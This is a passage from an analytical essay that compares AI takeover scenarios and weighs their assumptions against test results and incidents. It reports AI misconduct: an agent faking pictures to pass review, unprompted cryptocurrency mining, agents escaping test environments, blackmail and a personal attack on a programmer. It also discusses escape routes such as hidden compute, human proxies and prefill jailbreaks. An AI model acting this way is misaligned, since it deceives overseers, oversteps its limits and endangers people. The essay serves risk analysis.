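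### How the stories compare

| Story | Ability needed | Starting point | Source of power | Dependence on humans | Speed | Chance of being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence story | Far above human, including invention | One AI with internet access | New technology | Brief: a few unwitting helpers | Soon after the AI arrives | Low until the attack |
| *Stuxnet, not Skynet* | Superhuman strategy and hacking | Adviser inside an AI company | Control of rival AIs, then robots | High until robots run the economy | A few years | Low, because the AI fakes what inspectors see |
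| Mowshowitz's experiment | Superhuman, but no new technology | One AI loose on the internet | Money, hired people, no rivals | High until automation | Unspecified | High, but people fail to act |
| *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* | Superhuman hacking, later superintelligence | A company's model in training | Theft, copies abroad, rival governments | Host governments and paid workers | About two weeks | High: the developer notices within a day |
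| *AI could defeat all of us combined* | Skilled human | Hundreds of millions of copies | Numbers and earnings | Allies who provide property, or a hacked company | Unspecified | Moderate: some incidents, unclear threat |
| anithite's sketch | Roughly human, with expert hacking in one version | One user's account | Bought computing power and coercion | High: people do the physical work | Unspecified | High as crimes accumulate |

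Only *AI could defeat all of us combined* and anithite's sketch rely on human-level ability throughout, and they differ most in how they start. anithite's version needs only one person with an account and a bad prompt. The prompt supplies the motive that Karnofsky left out, and this start is plausible because AI companies have many users and some will certainly try one.

But starting small is also expensive. At the 2021 price, $1,000 buys 10^20 operations, which would run one of Karnofsky's copies for about twelve days. At the projected 2036 prices, it would run one for between five months and two years. Karnofsky's AIs begin with enough computing power for 300 million years of work, which their owners provide because they expect a profit. An agent that starts as a single copy would have to double its numbers 28 times to match them, and pay for every doubling while the police and the developer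 tried to stop it. anithite doesn't estimate what a copy could earn, so this growth is much less well supported than Karnofsky's copy count.

A takeover is also harder if a person has to supply the motive. Karnofsky assumes that AIs all over the world turn against humans together, including most of those people would use to defend themselves. A prompt typed by one user corrupts only that user's agent and any copies it manages to start. Millions of other copies of the same model would still be working for banks, police forces and the developer's security team, with the same abilities and far more computing power.

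## Whether the assumptions hold

For anithite's sketch to work, the AI has to be capable enough, fund itself, get people to do the physical work, have some reason to attempt a takeover, and beat opponents who also have AI. In 2023, whether an AI would meet these conditions was mostly a matter of opinion. Tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 now provide evidence on all of them, though some of it is limited.

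### Ability

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can do paid work from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by 358 Upwork freelancers, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, human judges compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

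When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, reached 16.1% by July 2026. Part of that gain came from a second agent that played a demanding client and sent faulty work back for correction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which was released in November.

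The best agent still fails on most projects, and it may not detect its failures. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead of human ones, the AI judges overrated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. An AI managing thousands of copies would have the same trouble checking their work.

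Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the successors to both, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

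Yet in testing before its release, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. Very few people could do either. "Human-level" describes such a system poorly, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the writer Ethan Mollick prefers "jagged AGI". Its abilities might average out close to a person's, but a long plan fails at the first necessary step the AI cannot do, however good it is at the others.

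Progress has been fastest on tasks that a computer can grade, roughly as anithite predicted. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The premise nearly holds for finding software flaws, which is a gradable task. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's cybersecurity skill could cause serious damage without safeguards. It said it had lifted some of those safeguards only for a small group of defenders. In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's count of new flaws had passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most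 of the increase to AI.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has barely changed. Many flaws are in obscure software or are hard to reach, and a criminal who has one way in doesn't need another. So a large number of flaws doesn't by itself lead to a large number of attacks. But the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also doubled, to roughly 1,400. The 1.4% share also reflects what human criminals find worth doing. An AI trying to control 95% of the world's devices, as in anithite's more technical route, would have reason to use flaws that those criminals ignore.

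### Paying its own way

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate of what a copy could earn. Its projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. Suppose an agent always spends the full $150, and clients pay in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest. The agent then breaks even when clients accept a quarter of its work (150 ÷ 600).

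- Fable 5, at 16.1%, would earn about $97 per project and lose $53.
- Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, would earn about $248 and make $98.

On these assumptions, AI agents went from loss to profit between July and November 2026. The estimate is too favorable, though, because the agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects, and the index provides clients that a real freelancer would have to find. Clients who got unusable work more than half the time would also leave bad reviews, and the agents would stop getting orders.

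Paying for many copies is a further problem. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, lists an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task in the firm's tests. A copy working nonstop at that rate would cost about $36 an hour, or $6,000 a week, sixty times the $100 in the earlier growth illustration. To cover their costs, a thousand copies would have to complete about 10,000 paid projects of this kind every week. Fable 5.2 is the most expensive of the 73 models on the firm's cost list. An agent could choose a cheaper one, but that model would probably win fewer jobs.

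Crime might earn an AI more than freelancing. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal researcher Krook (2026) cites an agent that hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency while the Chinese company Alibaba was training it, although neither its task nor its instructions called for this. The agent took two of the steps in anithite's story, obtaining computing power and using it for a money-making activity, without a malicious prompt. However, this happened during its developer's training run, and the developer noticed.

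Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. After disclosures like these, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". These events show that agents can get past some barriers, but neither these disclosures nor the Alibaba case is evidence that an agent has managed the harder task of staying outside for months while paying its bills.

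### People who work for an AI

Krook writes about the part of the sketch that sceptics found strangest, an AI that acts through hired people. An agent with a credit card and a login can already post jobs on Fiverr or Upwork, message the workers and pay them. A newer site, RentAHuman, was made for agents to hire people. The jobs listed there include taking photographs, attending meetings and tasting food. In one listing, an agent offered to pay somebody to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Some users call the site a scam, and its funding is unclear, so it is better evidence that agents can hire people than that they often do.

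Krook warns that an AI agent could split a crime into errands that are each legal on their own. For example, one person rents a van and another drives it to an address, and neither knows they are helping with a bank robbery. English law treats somebody used in this way as an "innocent agent" who is not guilty of the crime. Krook considers five scenarios and assesses the liability of the user, the AI, its developer and the hired worker in each, which gives 20 outcomes. Liability is clear in only one, where the user deliberately ordered the crime. Ten depend on what a person knew or intended, or on negligence, and the party is not liable in the other nine.

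People who don't know they are helping with a crime have no reason to fear prison, which partly answers the objection that human proxies, unlike an AI, are afraid of it. But they will stay unaware only while the errands look innocent. Workers who guard a server farm against the police or cut off a city's electricity would understand what they were doing. Each errand also leaves records with the hiring platform and the payment company, which investigators could put together.

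In the real cases behind Krook's scenarios, no AI hired a person to commit a crime. In one, a mentally ill man in Britain told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime, but the man had brought the plan to it himself.

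There is also some evidence about coercion, the method anithite emphasized. In one experiment, an AI threatened to reveal a user's affair. Outside the laboratory, an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer responded by publishing an account of the incident, which illustrates the weakness of using blackmail to build an organisation, since some victims will tell other people.

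### Where the aim comes from

Krook separates a user who orders a crime from an agent that commits one while pursuing a lawful instruction. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes a similar, older division between crimes with AI and crimes by AI, and notes that most writing on the subject treats humans as the planners and beneficiaries. anithite's story begins as a crime with AI, because a person types the prompt, and becomes a crime by AI once the agent has money and copies that the person doesn't control.

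The evidence that people will give such orders is strong. In November 2025 Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had got around the safety training of its model Claude and used it to attack thirty targets around the world. Claude did most of the work by itself, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. When researchers posing as would-be attackers asked ten chatbots about targets and weapons, eight helped in more than half of their answers. The research group FAR AI got past the safeguards of leading models by writing the beginning of an answer and letting the model continue it, which is close to what anithite expected from a base model.

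The evidence that AIs form aims by themselves is weaker. As far as anyone has shown, nobody ordered the cryptocurrency mining or the attack on the programmer. Both were harmful, but they don't show a lasting wish for power.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has explained why such a wish might not be enough. The classic argument assumes that an AI could take over easily and in many different ways, so it has almost nothing to lose by trying. An AI that might fail has to weigh the attempt against what it could get by behaving well. Suppose that it values a successful takeover at S, a failed one at F and its best peaceful option at B, and that its chance of success is p. Trying is worthwhile only if

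pS + (1 − p)F > B, which means p > (B − F) / (S − F).

With illustrative values of 100 for success, 60 for the peaceful option and 0 for failure, the AI needs a chance of success above 60%. If failure is worse than nothing, say −50 because the developer would delete or retrain the model, it needs a chance above 73%. Any reluctance to lie or to hurt people raises the required chance further. When success is nearly certain, almost none of this matters, and the AI needs only to prefer success to the peaceful option. Carlsmith also points out that the AI must care about results far enough ahead. For example, an agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year.

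Most of this doesn't apply to anithite's version. A model that continues a villain's plans doesn't compare conquest with a peaceful alternative, and a prompt that asks for world domination also gives it a long-term goal. Weighing the risks is left to the user, who may be reckless or may not expect the agent to achieve anything.

But an important part of Carlsmith's argument does apply. A human-level AI has few routes to power, so if training closes one, the AI cannot easily switch to another. If developers can make a model reliably refuse blackmail and large-scale hacking, the sketch's main methods will not work, whoever chose the aim. The Chinese hackers got around Claude's training, which suggests that developers could not yet do this in 2025.

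### Opponents with the same AI

A commenter on the essay *The bullseye framework* argued that an agent's chance of taking over depends mostly on its ability relative to other agents, and much less on its absolute ability. Another commenter, replying to MIRI, argued that if AIs about as good as people exist for several years before much better ones, the better ones will arrive in a world that already has the earlier AIs. The same reasoning applies more strongly to anithite's agent, because its opponents would have AIs just as clever.

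In cybersecurity, the defenders have some advantages. Anthropic gave some of them a less restricted model, while ordinary users of Fable 5 get answers from a weaker model when they ask about certain dangerous subjects. An attacker with a public account therefore has a worse tool than the people protecting the target, unless the attacker gets around the safeguards. Krook notes that a criminal could use an open model that requires no account. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts expect established controls and policy to contain most of the threat from AI agents. That is plausible for organisations that apply the controls, but an attacker can concentrate on those that don't.

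In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky answered the objection about a balance of power. He argued that giving many companies and governments access to AI doesn't help if the AIs have goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. Since many copies come from the same model, a shared fault in training might also turn the defenders' AIs against humans, but one user's prompt would not.

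Karnofsky also expected some warning signs, but doubted that people could act on them in time. In civil wars and revolutions, a population can go from peace to fighting quickly once its members see a chance to win together. This pattern fits Karnofsky's scenario, where the AIs are already in place and only have to wait. anithite's agent, which has to build its numbers first, is more like a criminal gang, and the police could investigate it at every stage.

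A commenter who replied to Carlsmith extended the puzzle about rare attacks to takeovers, pointing out that people already differ in their values, yet few try to seize the world. This has some force against claims that any powerful agent will try, but less against the sketch, because the sketch needs only one person to start an agent, and many people in history have wanted to rule the world.

### Surviving, doing damage and taking over

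In November 2026 a series of outages in the United States grounded flights for hours, disrupted banks and cut users off from Microsoft services for days. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, blamed superintelligence, telling Fox News "I believe that it's the SI" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking*). But bank executives and the National Security Agency told Congress that AI had found so many flaws that organisations were rushing out security updates faster than their systems could handle them (Tangermann 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Mullin also said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack.

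So AI can contribute to serious disruption even when no AI intends it. An AI that attacked deliberately might do more damage, but to take over it would also have to keep repair crews from undoing that damage.

Safety researchers have argued over whether the world could completely shut down human-level AIs that had escaped with their own weights. One participant thought it might be very hard, because the AIs could recruit people to buy chips in shops or set up fake AI companies, and could rent space from data centres that do little to check their customers. If the AIs worked as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, the police might never find them all, just as they rarely catch every member of a hacker network. Another commenter reported renting three servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, without showing identification.

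A sceptic replied that the more copies there are, the easier they are to detect. The sceptic thought governments would find it hard to prevent the crimes but fairly easy to stop criminals from paying for computing power. A third participant doubted that this would be easy, since it would mean controlling every sale or rental of such servers.

Their hardware estimates suggest that both sides are right, at different scales. One calculation assumed a very large model spread over 20 such servers, which together could produce about 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis's tests, so the 20 servers could run roughly 145 copies at that speed. Those servers would fit in a few rented rooms. The million copies that anithite imagined would need about 137,000 servers with more than a million chips, and the electricity to run them,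 which nobody could hide in ordinary offices.

The participant who expected rogue AIs to survive agreed that they would get only a small share of the world's chips, and that this share would probably shrink as governments took more care. This participant claimed only that such AIs might be hard to eliminate. To threaten a takeover or do major damage, they would probably need much greater abilities, many more resources or an existing position in something like the armed forces. Another participant worried more about AIs that had never escaped. A developer might give its own models wide access to its systems with few controls, and those models could then cause serious harm even if they lacked the skill to survive for a week after escaping.
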